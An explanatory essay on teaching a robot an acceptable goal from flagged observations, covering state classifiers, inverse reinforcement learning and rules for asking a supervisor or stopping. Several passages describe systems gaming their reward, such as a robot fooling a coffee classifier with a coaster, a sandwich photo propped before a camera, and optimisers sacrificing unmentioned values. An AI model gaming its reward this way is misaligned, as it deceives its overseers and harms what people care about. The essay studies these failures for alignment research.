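# Teaching an agent which outcomes are acceptable from flagged observations, and when it should ask or stop

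## The scheme and its parts

Learning a goal from flagged observations means giving a machine a task by example. People record the work and mark which of the recorded situations they want and which they don't. A learning program works out what separates the two, and the machine then tries to bring about situations of the wanted kind. No set of recordings covers everything, so the method also needs rules for whether the machine should carry on, ask a person, or stop when it meets something the recordings never showed. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what their users intend, have argued about versions of this idea since 2001. Robotics laboratories now routinely use the first part, learning the goal from marked recordings.

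In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) defines an agent as an entity that perceives and acts, which includes people, companies and thermostats. The agent here is an imaginary kitchen robot. Its *task*, the limited job someone wants it to do, is to make a cup of coffee and set it on the counter. The robot learns from recordings of people making coffee in one kitchen. Someone has flagged the good and bad end states in these recordings, none of which shows a vase.

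Arbital's *Task identification problem*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment, treats the main difficulty as communicating to the agent which outcomes fulfil the task, perhaps through labelled cases if it cannot take instructions in words. Arbital's *Goal-concept identification* separates this from the far larger project of teaching a machine everything people value. Someone who asks for a strawberry wants a real one, so the agent has to learn how real strawberries differ from plastic ones. Whether it may mug a passer-by to get one is a separate question. A vase in the coffee robot's way is hard to assign to either problem, because it has nothing to do with coffee, yet nobody would say the robot had done its job well if it broke it along the way.

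### From recording to action

Recording people at work produces a file of observations. A *world state* is how things actually are at a given moment: where the cup stands, how hot the coffee is, whether the milk has gone off. An *observation* is the robot's sensor data about that state, mostly camera images. Robotics papers use separate symbols for the two; *Dream2Reward* (2026), for instance, uses *s* for the underlying state and *o* for the visual observation. The difference matters because observations can indicate a good state that doesn't exist. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues imagine a system meant to put a sandwich in a room. It instead props a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera and puts a rock of the right weight on the scale. Engineers often ignore the difference for convenience. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and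 colleagues (2025) trained a real robot to make espresso and treated each observation as if it were the full state, acknowledging in a footnote that this is not true in general.

Recordings close to what the coffee robot would need already exist. *COFFAIL* (Mitrevski and Salunke, 2026) records a two-armed robot performing seven kitchen skills, including picking up a cup, pouring, stirring and putting a spoon in the sink. The robot mostly followed hand-written scripts, though sometimes a person guided its arms. The dataset contains camera images, joint readings, hand positions and movement commands from 79 successful episodes and 48 failed ones. For safety, the pouring episodes used small noodles instead of liquid, so they include no examples of a wet counter.

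A person then adds flags to the recordings. A *flag* is a label that marks a recorded state as desired or undesired. For example, a full cup upright on the counter is desired, and a puddle is undesired. This step produces a set of pairs, each an observation with its flag. Mitrevski and Salunke annotated their failures by hand, noting where each anomaly began and ended and adding a comment. Their anomalies include collisions, missing objects, and moments when something blocked the camera. The coffee may be fine even when the camera is blocked. Whoever flags a recording judges the world through the sensors, so an undesired flag can reflect a fault in the world or in the sensors.

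Training turns those pairs into a *state classifier*, a function that takes an observation and returns the probability that the state behind it is desired. This is supervised learning, in which a program receives labelled examples and produces a rule for labelling new ones. The classifier then supplies the *reward*, the number that the agent's training tries to make large. *PAKT* (2026), a paper on robot assembly tasks such as pushing a memory module into its slot, shows how plain the arrangement can be. A small network looks at images from the robot's wrist camera and returns a score between 0 and 1. Call it *p*(*o*). The reward is

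*r* = 1 if *p*(*o*) > 0.85, and *r* = 0 otherwise.

Each of the four tasks in *PAKT* has its own classifier, because success looks different in each. A similar classifier for coffee might give 0.97 to a full cup and 0.30 to a half-full one, and the robot would receive 1 for the full cup and 0 for the half-full one.

The next step takes the reward and a stream of observations and produces a *policy*, the rule by which the agent picks an action in each situation. In reinforcement learning, the agent finds its policy by trying actions and shifting towards those that bring more reward. Amin and colleagues improved their espresso robot this way. People labelled each whole attempt by its outcome, and these labels set the reward directly, without a state classifier. A second network learned to predict how many steps remained until success, so that training could favour actions that improved the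 forecast. The robot then made espresso for 13 hours straight. People still had to label outcomes even though the robot also takes instructions in ordinary language, the channel that Arbital warned might be missing.

So far, the robot cannot detect when its training might not apply. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in the training data and those the agent meets in use. It can come from the world, as when somebody puts a vase on the counter. It can also come from the agent, because a policy trained to increase reward can reach states that no person at work ever produced. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that a reward can be accurate on the existing records and still fail once training moves the policy into unfamiliar states. The agent therefore needs a comparison step that takes the new observation and the training data and measures how well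 the data can guide the agent here. The measure may be a *novelty score*, a number for how much the scene differs from the recordings, or it may be how much the rules that fit all the flags disagree about the scene.

If the measure is low, the robot proceeds. Above a help threshold, it asks its *supervisor*, the person or system on call, whose answer can be added to the data as a new flag. For example, the robot might send a picture of the vase and ask whether it may push it aside. Above a halt threshold, it abandons the task and carries out a *fallback*, such as holding still. In Amin and colleagues' work, the person watching decides when to step in, whereas in this scheme the agent has to recognise its own ignorance and decide when to ask or stop.

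### Why learn a goal from examples

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) compares specifying a goal to recognizing cats in video. Writing a rule by hand for spotting cats is close to impossible, but programmers can build a system that learns to spot them from examples. Perhaps an agent could learn goals the same way, instead of having them written down. For example, every good recording of coffee-making shows a cup that is upright, full, clean and clear of the counter's edge, so nobody has to think of those conditions or list them.

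When an objective lists only some of the things people care about, a system may sacrifice the others. Russell described this problem in a 2014 comment for the website Edge, which the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford republished. A system that optimises over *n* variables, when its objective depends on only *k* of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables, the solution may be terrible. Suppose the coffee robot's objective mentions only a full cup and the time taken. The way round the vase takes 12 seconds and the way through it takes 9. The robot will go through the vase to save three seconds, even if it knows what a vase is, because its objective doesn't count the damage.

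Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned this remark into a theorem. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world, but the robot's objective mentions only *J* of them, with *J* smaller than *L*. The attributes compete for limited resources. If the robot's optimisation settles at a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could reduce one of those attributes slightly, use the freed resources to increase a mentioned one, and score higher, so it would not have settled yet. In their example, the designers of a recommender system care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but reward only two of the four. Whichever two they pick, overall value rises at first, then falls, and eventually drops below its starting level.

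The result requires that the objective keep rising with every attribute it mentions and that the neglected attributes trade off against those. A robot that receives 1 for any score above 0.85 doesn't meet the first condition, because it gains nothing by making the cup look better past that point. If the vase is in the far corner, avoiding it takes no extra time, so there is no trade-off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also point out that the final state need not be bad, and they prove a second theorem that identifies when loss is certain. But most owners want their coffee soon, and once faster completion earns more, Russell's description again applies to a vase on the shortest path.

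Flagged examples bring more variables into the objective, including many that no programmer would list. They cannot bring in a variable that never varied in the recordings, so they do not fully specify the goal. The cat analogy is also weaker than it looks because a cat recogniser only labels the pictures it is given, while a state classifier supplies the target for a search. A search for the highest score will find states that the classifier wrongly scores highly as readily as states in which there is coffee.

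### Where the idea came from

Bill Hibbard made an early proposal of this kind in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a column in a computer graphics journal. He distrusted robot laws like Isaac Asimov's because laws are ambiguous and a clever enough machine would look for loopholes. He wanted simple machines to learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness from faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build the trained recogniser into a more intelligent machine as its values. The recogniser acts as a state classifier and the reward is based on its output, but the plan doesn't specify when the machine should ask or stop.

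The alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces, and he repeats the objection in *Magical Categories*. In Soares's version, the machine builds cheap animatronic dolls that imitate happy people. Hibbard (2006) replied in an open email that a system unable to tell a human from a smiley face is not intelligent, so the example proves little about intelligent machines. He still withdrew the hard-wiring, and wanted the machine to keep learning what people and their emotions look like.

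The withdrawal matters more than the rebuttal. A machine can be excellent at predicting the world and still get its reward from a crude recogniser that someone froze years earlier, in which case it uses its predictive skill to satisfy the recogniser. Six years later, in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded a different mistake, which was that the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. Soares cites this note as an admission of the animatronics flaw, but in it Hibbard still calls the smiley-face claim an error and says that his own admission makes it moot.

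Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called this approach "inductive value learning". His agent builds a causal model of the world, predicts the outcomes of its possible actions and takes the action whose outcome it rates highest. Labelled data change the ratings. Soares also added a requirement missing from Hibbard's column, that the agent notice dimensions on which it has no training data and ask its operators about them. In 2016 Taylor and colleagues, at the same institute, listed this first among eight research problems and called it inductive ambiguity identification. They noted that Amodei and colleagues had described nearly the same problem as robustness to distributional change, where one answer is to detect novelty and then behave cautiously. The robots that now learn from success classifiers mostly fit parts into sockets, but Taylor and colleagues wanted methods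 that would still work on machines far more capable than any that existed in 2016, with guarantees as strong as no significant mistakes after a certain period.

### Outcomes, actions and pairs

People use flags to judge outcomes. They can also judge an agent's actions or say which of two results they prefer, and each kind of judgement gives the agent different information.

When a person rates actions, the agent learns what to do next, regardless of the outcome. Taylor and colleagues give the example of TAMER, a 2009 framework by Knox and Stone in which the agent pursues a person's short-term approval of its behaviour. A rater watching the coffee robot could mark down the swing towards the vase before anything broke. But the rater has to understand the action, and some faults are harder to spot than to commit, as when a program that writes novels may have copied one, an example Taylor and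 colleagues mention. Outcome flags let the agent find its own route to the coffee, which is useful but could also lead it to break the vase.

Some methods judge an action by its probable outcome. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) distinguishes a classifier that labels a state as successful or not from an estimate of how likely an action in a given state is to lead to success. While a robot making coffee still has an empty cup, the classifier labels every observation unsuccessful, so the robot can't learn from those labels whether to reach for the beans or the sink. An estimate of how likely each movement is to lead to success can guide the robot at that stage.

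Developers usually train chatbots on comparisons, in which people choose between two answers to the same question. *Physical AI* reports that PEBBLE, a robotics method, learns a graded reward from such choices. If someone prefers a half-full cup to a smashed one, the agent learns that half-full ranks higher, but not whether it is acceptable. An agent that must decide whether to carry on or stop needs to know this, and a flag records it directly, at least for the states that somebody recorded.

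## What recorded human behaviour reveals

Even before anyone flags them, recordings of someone making coffee contain evidence about her preferences. She takes a clean cup from the shelf, leaves the dirty one in the sink, and waits for the machine to finish before lifting the cup. A learning program can copy these actions or try to work out what she wanted.

### Copying actions and inferring rewards

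*Imitation*, or behavioural cloning, trains a policy by supervised learning, with situations as the inputs and the actions the person took in them as the labels. It requires no assumption that the actions were good, as Rawat and Rust point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods from economics and machine learning. If the person spills a little milk every morning, the robot learns to spill it too. The copied actions also suit her arms and her kitchen, so reaching where she reached won't work if somebody moves the coffee machine to another counter.

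*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward that would explain someone's actions, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds a policy. The robot can then use the inferred reward to plan its own route in a kitchen with a different layout. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues in which a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to walk through an imitation method, then failed completely when the experimenters disabled two of its legs. An ant that pursued an inferred reward learned to crawl instead. The proof that this method recovers the true reward holds only under special conditions, including that actions have predictable results and that the reward depends only on states.

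The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Engineers inferred from 110 million trips how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The inferred reward has 360 million parameters, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Travellers choose between roads every day, so the data contain many examples of that choice, whereas people rarely choose between sparing a vase and breaking it.

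### Allowing for mistakes

People don't always take the best action, so the program needs a rule connecting values to behaviour that tolerates lapses. The usual rule makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value:

*P*(*a* | *s*) = exp(*βQ*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(*βQ*(*s*, *a*′)), summing over all available actions *a*′.

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value of taking action *a* in state *s*, including the reward the person can expect afterwards. The number *β* measures how reliably she picks the better action. At *β* = 0 she chooses at random, and when *β* is large she almost always chooses the best action.

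Suppose she can rinse the cup first, with a value of 3, or fill it straight away, with a value of 1. If *β* = 1, the probability of rinsing is *e*³/(*e*³ + *e*¹) = 20.1/22.8, or 0.88. At *β* = 0.5 it falls to 0.73, and at *β* = 3 it rises above 0.99.

The program has to do this calculation in reverse. If she rinses the cup in 88 of 100 recordings, the odds are 88 to 12, and their natural logarithm, about 2, equals *β* times the difference between the two values. The difference could be 2 with *β* = 1, or 4 with *β* = 0.5. It could also be −2 with *β* = −1, which would describe someone who prefers dirty cups but usually picks the option she likes less. Programs exclude this last possibility by assuming that *β* is positive, which the recordings can't confirm. Adding 10 to both values also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so even with that assumption the recordings can't show whether she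 finds an unrinsed cup acceptable, only that she prefers a rinsed one.

Rawat and Rust report that one version of the rule correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers in data held back from training. They also explain that economists derive the same formula from a different premise, in which people always choose what is best for them but consider things that the observer can't see. On this view, the 12 unrinsed cups were deliberate choices, not lapses, perhaps because the cups had just come out of the dishwasher.

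### Preferences in the state of a room

A robot may be able to learn what people want from the state of their surroundings, without any recording of behaviour. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) imagine that Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the vase on the way. The vase is intact, and if Alice didn't care about vases she might well have broken it by now, so she probably wants it whole. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) applies the same reasoning to an untrodden carpet, which suggests that people have been walking around it.

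The robot doesn't know what Alice did, so it considers every past that could have led to the room it sees. For each candidate set of reward weights *θ*, the noisy-choice rule gives the probability of each past. The robot adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that end in the observed state *s*₀:

*p*(*s*₀ | *θ*) = Σ *p*(past ending in *s*₀ | *θ*).

It then picks the weights that make this sum largest. Suppose Alice has crossed the room twice, each time by one of three routes, and only the middle route breaks the vase. That makes nine possible pasts, of which four leave the vase intact. If she is indifferent to both vases and routes, each past has probability 1/9, and the four add up to 0.44. If she dislikes broken vases enough to take the middle route only 2% of the time, they add up to 0.96. After ten crossings the figures are 0.02 and 0.82, so an intact vase is much stronger evidence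 that she cares. For the coffee robot, therefore, it matters how long the vase has been on the counter. If the vase arrived this morning and nobody has made coffee since, finding it intact is no evidence that people avoid breaking it when they make coffee.

Shah and colleagues added the inferred reward to the task reward and tested the result in five small grid worlds. In one, the robot avoided the vase. In another, it avoided stepping on a toy train, while a robot using a rival method that penalised any change to the room immediately broke the train, which kept it in the same place. In the third, the robot had no task, but it saw apples in a basket and picked more. In the fourth, it saw a running train and one missing battery, and correctly inferred that Alice wanted the train to keep running. It also inferred that she disliked batteries, since either preference would explain why she had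 used one up. In the fifth, the robot broke a vase.

These robots had exact models of their environments, and the researchers told them which features might matter, such as the number of broken vases. A real robot would have neither advantage, and it couldn't list every possible past.

*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the list of possible pasts with samples. It trained one network to predict the action that came before a given state, and another to predict the state before that action. Starting from the observed state, these networks simulate a past. The program then simulates forward from the beginning of that past, using the policy implied by its current estimate of the reward, and compares the two runs. If the estimate is that Alice wants the vase broken, the forward run breaks it, but the vase was intact in the observed state where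 the backward run started, so the program lowers the reward for breaking vases.

The researchers tested this on simulated bodies. They trained a policy on the true reward, took a few states from its movements, and asked their program to recover the behaviour. One comparison method skipped the simulated past and simply rewarded resemblance to the average observed state. Another was GAIL, an imitation method, which also received the actions. The scores below are averages over three runs, with ten observed states each:

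| Task | Trained on the true reward | Simulating the past | Resembling the average state | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 1,000 | 335 | 3 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah running forwards | 13,236 | 6,917 | 6,245 | −296 |
| Cheetah running backwards | 13,361 | 7,917 | 12,829 | −283 |
| Hopping, with a penalty for falling | 3,363 | 2,998 | 3,103 | 784 |

The simple averaging method did better on two of the four tasks, and by a wide margin when the cheetah ran backwards. A single snapshot of a running body includes the speed of every joint, which is almost enough to identify the goal. Simulating the past helped with less obvious skills. It let the cheetah learn from one state to balance on its front leg fairly well, though it sometimes fell over, and neither of the simpler state-based methods produced anything similar. Lindner and colleagues found the backward networks hard to train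 and kept the simulated pasts to ten steps or fewer. The observed states also came from trained policies, whereas the state of a real kitchen results from the actions of several people who may want different things.

### Why behaviour does not settle the goal

Many rewards fit the same behaviour. The simplest is a constant. If every state is worth zero, no action is better than any other, so whatever the person did was optimal. Another sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. Rawat and Rust show that this reproduces her behaviour perfectly when *β* = 1. Under this reward, she presses the left button on the coffee machine because she enjoys pressing it. A robot with the same reward would make good coffee on that machine, but it would still press the left button on a new machine where that button dispenses hot water.

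Watching the person in more than one environment can remove this kind of doubt. If she switches to the right button on the new machine, she evidently wanted the coffee. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant. But the proof assumes that the program knows how she turns preferences into choices.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward *R* and a planner *p*, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the policy, *p*(*R*), and has to infer both *R* and *p* from it.

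Now define an opposite planner, −*p*, which does with any reward what *p* would do with its negative. In symbols, −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Give this planner the opposite reward and the two minus signs cancel:

−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(−(−*R*)) = *p*(*R*).

Someone who loves coffee and is good at getting what she wants behaves exactly like someone who hates coffee and always chooses what she likes least. Because they act the same way in every situation, watching them for longer would not reveal which is which. A robot that concluded that the first person hates coffee would throw her coffee away.

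Favouring simple explanations would do little to rule out the second story, although most people would reject it as far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By that measure the second story is almost exactly as simple as the first, since it needs only two extra minus signs. Some useless explanations are even simpler, or at least close to the simplest possible. One pairs a reward of zero with a planner that ignores its reward and always outputs the recorded behaviour. Any explanation that fits has to generate the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program that outputs the behaviour, and this one is barely longer than that program.

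They also conjecture that the true explanation is much longer, because it has to specify human biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They argue for this conjecture but don't prove it. The argument about minus signs doesn't depend on it, because even if the true explanation were very simple, its opposite would be nearly as simple.

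When many theories fit the same data, preferring the simple ones has served scientists well, but a scientist can often settle for a theory that predicts correctly. The robot needs more than that, because all of these explanations predict the person's behaviour perfectly and it has to choose one reward to act on. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people routinely judge what others want and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity, and that a machine would need some of them too.

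### Assuming some competence

An obvious assumption to add is that people are fairly good, though not necessarily perfect, at getting what they want. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who allows a month for a paper, expects it to take two weeks, and still unintentionally misses the deadline. A program that accounts for how people misjudge time could infer what the student wanted, but one that applies the wrong bias might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night.

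The researchers tested whether a program could learn such biases from data. They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator moving around a grid with seven rewarding or harmful squares. Some looked only a few steps ahead, some were overconfident, and some were tempted by small rewards nearby. Half of the twelve kinds also made random errors. A neural network had to infer both how the demonstrators planned and what their rewards were. Its score was the true reward an agent could earn by following the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

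The network scored 86% on average when it started as a model of a perfectly rational planner and then adjusted to the data, but only 3% when it started without that assumption. The data were the same in both cases, so the initial assumption of competence accounted for almost all of the score. A network that assumed perfect rationality throughout did less well, averaging 67% and scoring only 8.5% on a demonstrator whose sole defect was random error. One that assumed noisy choices throughout scored 80%.

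This supports assuming that demonstrators are competent as a starting point, with two reservations. First, the network planned poorly, and its errors outweighed what it gained by learning about biases. An exact planner scored 98% for a perfectly rational demonstrator. Second, the study included no real people. The researchers designed the demonstrators, and most were close enough to competent for the assumption to be true.

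Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that a very slight error in the model of how people choose can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. But irrational behaviour can sometimes reveal more about a person's preferences than rational behaviour does. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two prizes lie near a hole. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever prize she prefers, so her behaviour doesn't reveal her preference, while an over-optimistic person reveals hers by taking the risk and heading for her favourite.

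*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) replaces a full model of human error with an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible result. The method keeps every reward consistent with all the limits. It can provably recover the rewards that a perfect demonstrator's behaviour would imply, if one demonstrator comes close enough to perfect or if the demonstrators together cover enough situations. Somebody still has to supply the limits, and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that they can't be inferred from behaviour alone.

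### The states nobody recorded

A program can interpret people's behaviour more easily when they act competently, but competent people also avoid the states that a robot most needs to learn about. The fifth world in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* had a vase far from Alice's path and directly on the robot's. No sensible route would have taken Alice near the vase, so finding it intact gave the robot no evidence about her preferences. The robot gave broken vases a weight close to zero and walked through it. When the researchers withheld Alice's starting point, the robot avoided the vase, because it also considered starting points from which she would have had to go around it.

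Something can be missing from the recordings because it is forbidden, because it is impossible, or because nobody needed it. In the coffee recordings, nobody pours coffee into the toaster, leaves a cup hanging in mid-air, or uses the blue mug. A model of physics can rule out the floating cup, but to interpret the unused mug, the program has to know what options the person had. If the blue mug stood next to the white one for 20 mornings and she never used it, she probably dislikes it, because the chance of ignoring it every time would be about one in a million if she liked them equally. If it was behind a stack of plates, she may not have bothered to get it out.

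The toaster is harder because pouring coffee into it gains the person nothing, so she wouldn't do it even if she didn't mind the damage. Suppose filling the cup has a value of 3, and pouring coffee into the toaster has a value of −5 if it merely wastes coffee or −50 if it is a disaster. With *β* = 1, she would do it about three times in 10,000 if the value were −5, and practically never if it were −50. A hundred recordings would probably contain no instance in either case, so they can't show whether the action is pointless or catastrophic. Rawat and Rust report a related result that a family of methods that match an expert's behaviour, including GAIL, leave the values of actions undetermined outside the expert's data.

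de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, thinks that a machine could fill such gaps by reasoning from one value to another. He has never had the chance to show that he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, yet anyone can guess it, because people value their health. In his proposal, the value of an outcome is whatever it is worth in itself, plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about. Suppose a cut foot is worth −10, and a broken vase raises the chance of one from 1% to 21%. The broken vase is then worth −2 on that account alone, even if nobody has ever shown an attitude to vases.

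The idea suits dangers that matter because of their consequences. A robot using it would not recognise the value of a vase that somebody treasures because her grandmother made it, unless it had learned that separately. The idea also needs the more basic values to be right, and those have to be learned from behaviour, so the doubts about planners and rewards apply to them too. De Font-Reaulx gives a formula but reports no experiment. Working systems for learning people's values are still scarce, according to *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

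Examples of bad states help an agent distinguish harmful states from unfamiliar ones. *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) proposes learning a reward directly from expert data, without training a policy at the same time, so that people can inspect and correct it. The learned reward is high for states like those in the expert's data and low for negative examples, if there are any. Without negative examples, all other regions are "only implicitly negative", so the blue mug and the flooded toaster both score poorly because they are unfamiliar. Two flags from a person would separate them, if someone can show the robot a flooded toaster without damaging one.

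## Turning flags into a goal the agent pursues

Flags on the blue mug and the flooded toaster would give the robot information about which states people want. To let the robot act on that information, designers can fit a state classifier to the flags and train a policy on its scores. The robot may still make no coffee, even if the classifier is right about nearly every recorded image and the policy earns high scores, because the robot can find an unrecorded state that the classifier wrongly scores as good.

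### Fitting the classifier

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, set out the basic procedure. Each observation *o*ₙ has a flag *y*ₙ, which is 1 for a desired state and 0 for an undesired one. Training adjusts the classifier, a neural network with output *p*(*o*), to reduce a quantity called the cross-entropy loss:

*L* = −Σ [*y*ₙ log *p*(*o*ₙ) + (1 − *y*ₙ) log(1 − *p*(*o*ₙ))], summing over all flagged observations.

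Only one of the two terms counts for any given observation, because either *y*ₙ or 1 − *y*ₙ is zero. A full cup flagged as desired adds 0.03 to the loss if the network gives it a probability of 0.97, and 1.20 if the network gives it 0.30. A puddle flagged as undesired adds 3.51 if the network gives it 0.97. Confident mistakes therefore add the most to the loss, and the program removes them first.

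Collecting the flags can be quick. In *PAKT*, a person steers the robot arm through short runs and holds down a button whenever the part is properly in place. The program labels frames taken with the button down as successes and all other frames as failures. This produces about 1,500 successes and 3,000 failures per task.

A classifier can also represent goals that a single target picture can't. Singh and colleagues taught a robot to put a book on a shelf with several empty slots, using example pictures of books in different slots. The robot learned to use whichever slot suited its starting position, usually the nearest. A robot matching one photograph would have carried the book to the same slot every time. Similarly, a coffee classifier can accept a full cup anywhere on the counter.

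### From a probability to a reward

The simplest way to turn the classifier's output into a reward is to take its logarithm, *r* = log *p*(*o*), as Singh and colleagues did. The reward is then zero when the classifier gives success a probability of 1 and negative otherwise, so the robot accumulates negative reward for as long as the cup is empty.

The logarithm gives the robot the most guidance when it is far from success. Raising the probability from 0.01 to 0.10 increases the reward by 2.3, while raising it from 0.85 to 0.99 increases it by only 0.15. If moving the cup under the spout makes the scene look slightly more like success, the robot earns reward for moving it there before any coffee flows.

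This works only if the probability changes gradually, but a neural network's output often jumps from near 0 to near 1 after a small change in the image. Singh and colleagues smoothed the output by training on blended images. For example, an image blended from 70% full cup and 30% empty cup would get the label 0.7. In their simulated tests, blending greatly improved performance at opening a door and picking up a ball, but slightly reduced it at pushing a mug.

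The alternative is a cut-off, like the 0.85 in *PAKT*, but a robot starting from scratch would then have to fill a cup by chance before it learned anything. *PAKT* avoids this by giving the robot 20 demonstrations of each task and having a person take over the arm when training goes wrong.

Either reward can then be used with ordinary reinforcement learning. A run can produce tens of thousands of observations, far too many for a person to label, so the classifier has to label nearly all of them.

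### How a policy exploits the classifier

The loss counts only flagged observations, so training does not correct the classifier's output on images unlike them. Suppose the camera looks down on the counter, so a full cup appears as a brown disc inside a white ring. An empty cup with a brown coaster on top looks much the same, but nobody has recorded one. If the robot puts a coaster there during practice, the classifier may give it a high score, and reinforcement learning will then make the robot more likely to do it again, even if it has no intention to cheat.

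Singh and colleagues call this exploiting the classifier. They write that a fixed classifier can avoid being exploited only if its negative examples cover the entire range of possible states, which nobody can collect for a kitchen.

Even an accurate classifier can approve mostly bad plans. Suppose the robot considers 10,000 plans, of which 100 would produce coffee, and the classifier approves 95% of the good plans and 5% of the bad ones:

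| | Plans | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 100 | 95 |
| Bad | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 590 |

The classifier labels 95% of plans correctly, but 84% of the plans it labels good are actually bad, because bad plans are much more common than good ones. A robot that picked at random from the plans labeled good would make coffee about one time in six.

Picking the plan with the highest score is safer if the wrongly approved plans score only just above the cut-off, but some may score higher than any good plan. Good plans lead to scenes that resemble the recordings, so their scores stay close to those of recorded successes. Bad plans can lead almost anywhere, including to images on which the network's output has nothing to do with coffee. If a few of the 495 wrongly approved plans get extremely high scores, the robot will pick one of them every time, and its chance of making coffee will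 fall from one in six to zero.

A wider search makes this more likely, even if the classifier stays the same. Suppose each bad plan independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of outscoring every good plan. With 100 bad plans, the chance that at least one does so is about 10%. With 9,900, it is about 99.995%, so the robot will almost certainly choose a bad plan.

Reinforcement learning is a search of this kind, since the policy keeps moving towards states with high scores. Singh and colleagues therefore worry much more about wrong approvals than wrong rejections. If the classifier rejects a good cup near the edge of the picture, the robot can still succeed by putting the cup somewhere else. But the robot may stop making coffee if the classifier approves the coaster.

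False successes can also come from a faulty prediction of what the robot's actions would do. In *WoVR+*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train robot policies inside a world model, a network that generates video of the predicted results of the robot's actions. The video can look plausible but be physically wrong. For example, it might show a coffee robot tipping the jug beside the cup and the cup filling anyway. The classifier would correctly detect a full cup in the video, but the policy would learn a movement that fails in a real kitchen. *WoVR+* reduces such errors by starting many imagined runs from recorded intermediate states, so mistakes have less time to accumulate.

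### Using the robot's own states as negative examples

One remedy, which Fu and colleagues published in 2018 as VICE, is to treat whatever the robot does during practice as a failure. VICE starts with examples of success only. The robot stores camera images as it practises, and the program trains the classifier to tell the flagged successes from a sample of those images. The robot then practises with the updated classifier, and the cycle repeats. If the robot starts putting coasters on cups, pictures of coasters accumulate among the negatives and their score falls, so the robot no longer earns a high reward for doing this.

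Nobody has to label the negatives, but the method needs many positive examples because it learns what success looks like only from the initial images. With too few, the classifier can memorise them and reject real successes that look slightly different. Singh and colleagues report that VICE typically used around 50,000 success images when learning from camera images, and needed millions of practice steps. They reduced the number of steps by reusing old experience instead of discarding it after each update.

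The method also labels the robot's successes as failures. Once the robot starts making coffee, pictures of full cups appear among both the positives and the negatives, and an ordinary classifier would respond by lowering their score. VICE corrects for this by building the policy into the classifier:

*D*(*s*, *a*) = exp(*f*(*s*)) / [exp(*f*(*s*)) + *π*(*a* | *s*)].

Here *D* is the estimated probability that a state *s* and action *a* come from the success examples and not from the robot's practice, *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the current policy takes that action, and *f*(*s*) is the robot's reward. When the policy often takes an action, *π* is large, which already makes *D* low, so the program can classify the robot's own successes as practice without reducing *f*. In theory, *f* equals the log probability of success once training has settled, but a real robot may not reach that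 point in a few hours of practice.

Unless people can flag hypothetical behaviour in advance, the robot also has to enter a bad state before a picture of that state can become a negative example. This is acceptable if the bad state is a coaster on a cup, but not if it is a broken vase.

### Asking a person about the highest-rated states

Singh and colleagues' own remedy was to ask a person. At fixed intervals, the program picks the highest-scoring image the robot has seen since the last question, and a person says whether it shows a success. The program adds the image and its label to the data, retrains the classifier, and lets the robot continue.

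Asking about the images the classifier is least sure of is more common, but it didn't work very well when the researchers tried it. Those questions help make a classifier accurate everywhere, but the robot will spend its time where the scores are high, so errors there matter most. In the example of 10,000 plans, 84% of the approved plans were bad, so most questions about randomly chosen approved plans would expose a mistake that the robot might otherwise exploit.

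The agent asked only 25 questions while learning to push a mug onto a coaster, 50 for draping a cloth over a box and 75 for shelving a book. It was also given 80 pictures of successful outcomes for each task. But training took between 90 minutes and four hours, with a question every two to five minutes, so somebody had to stay available throughout.

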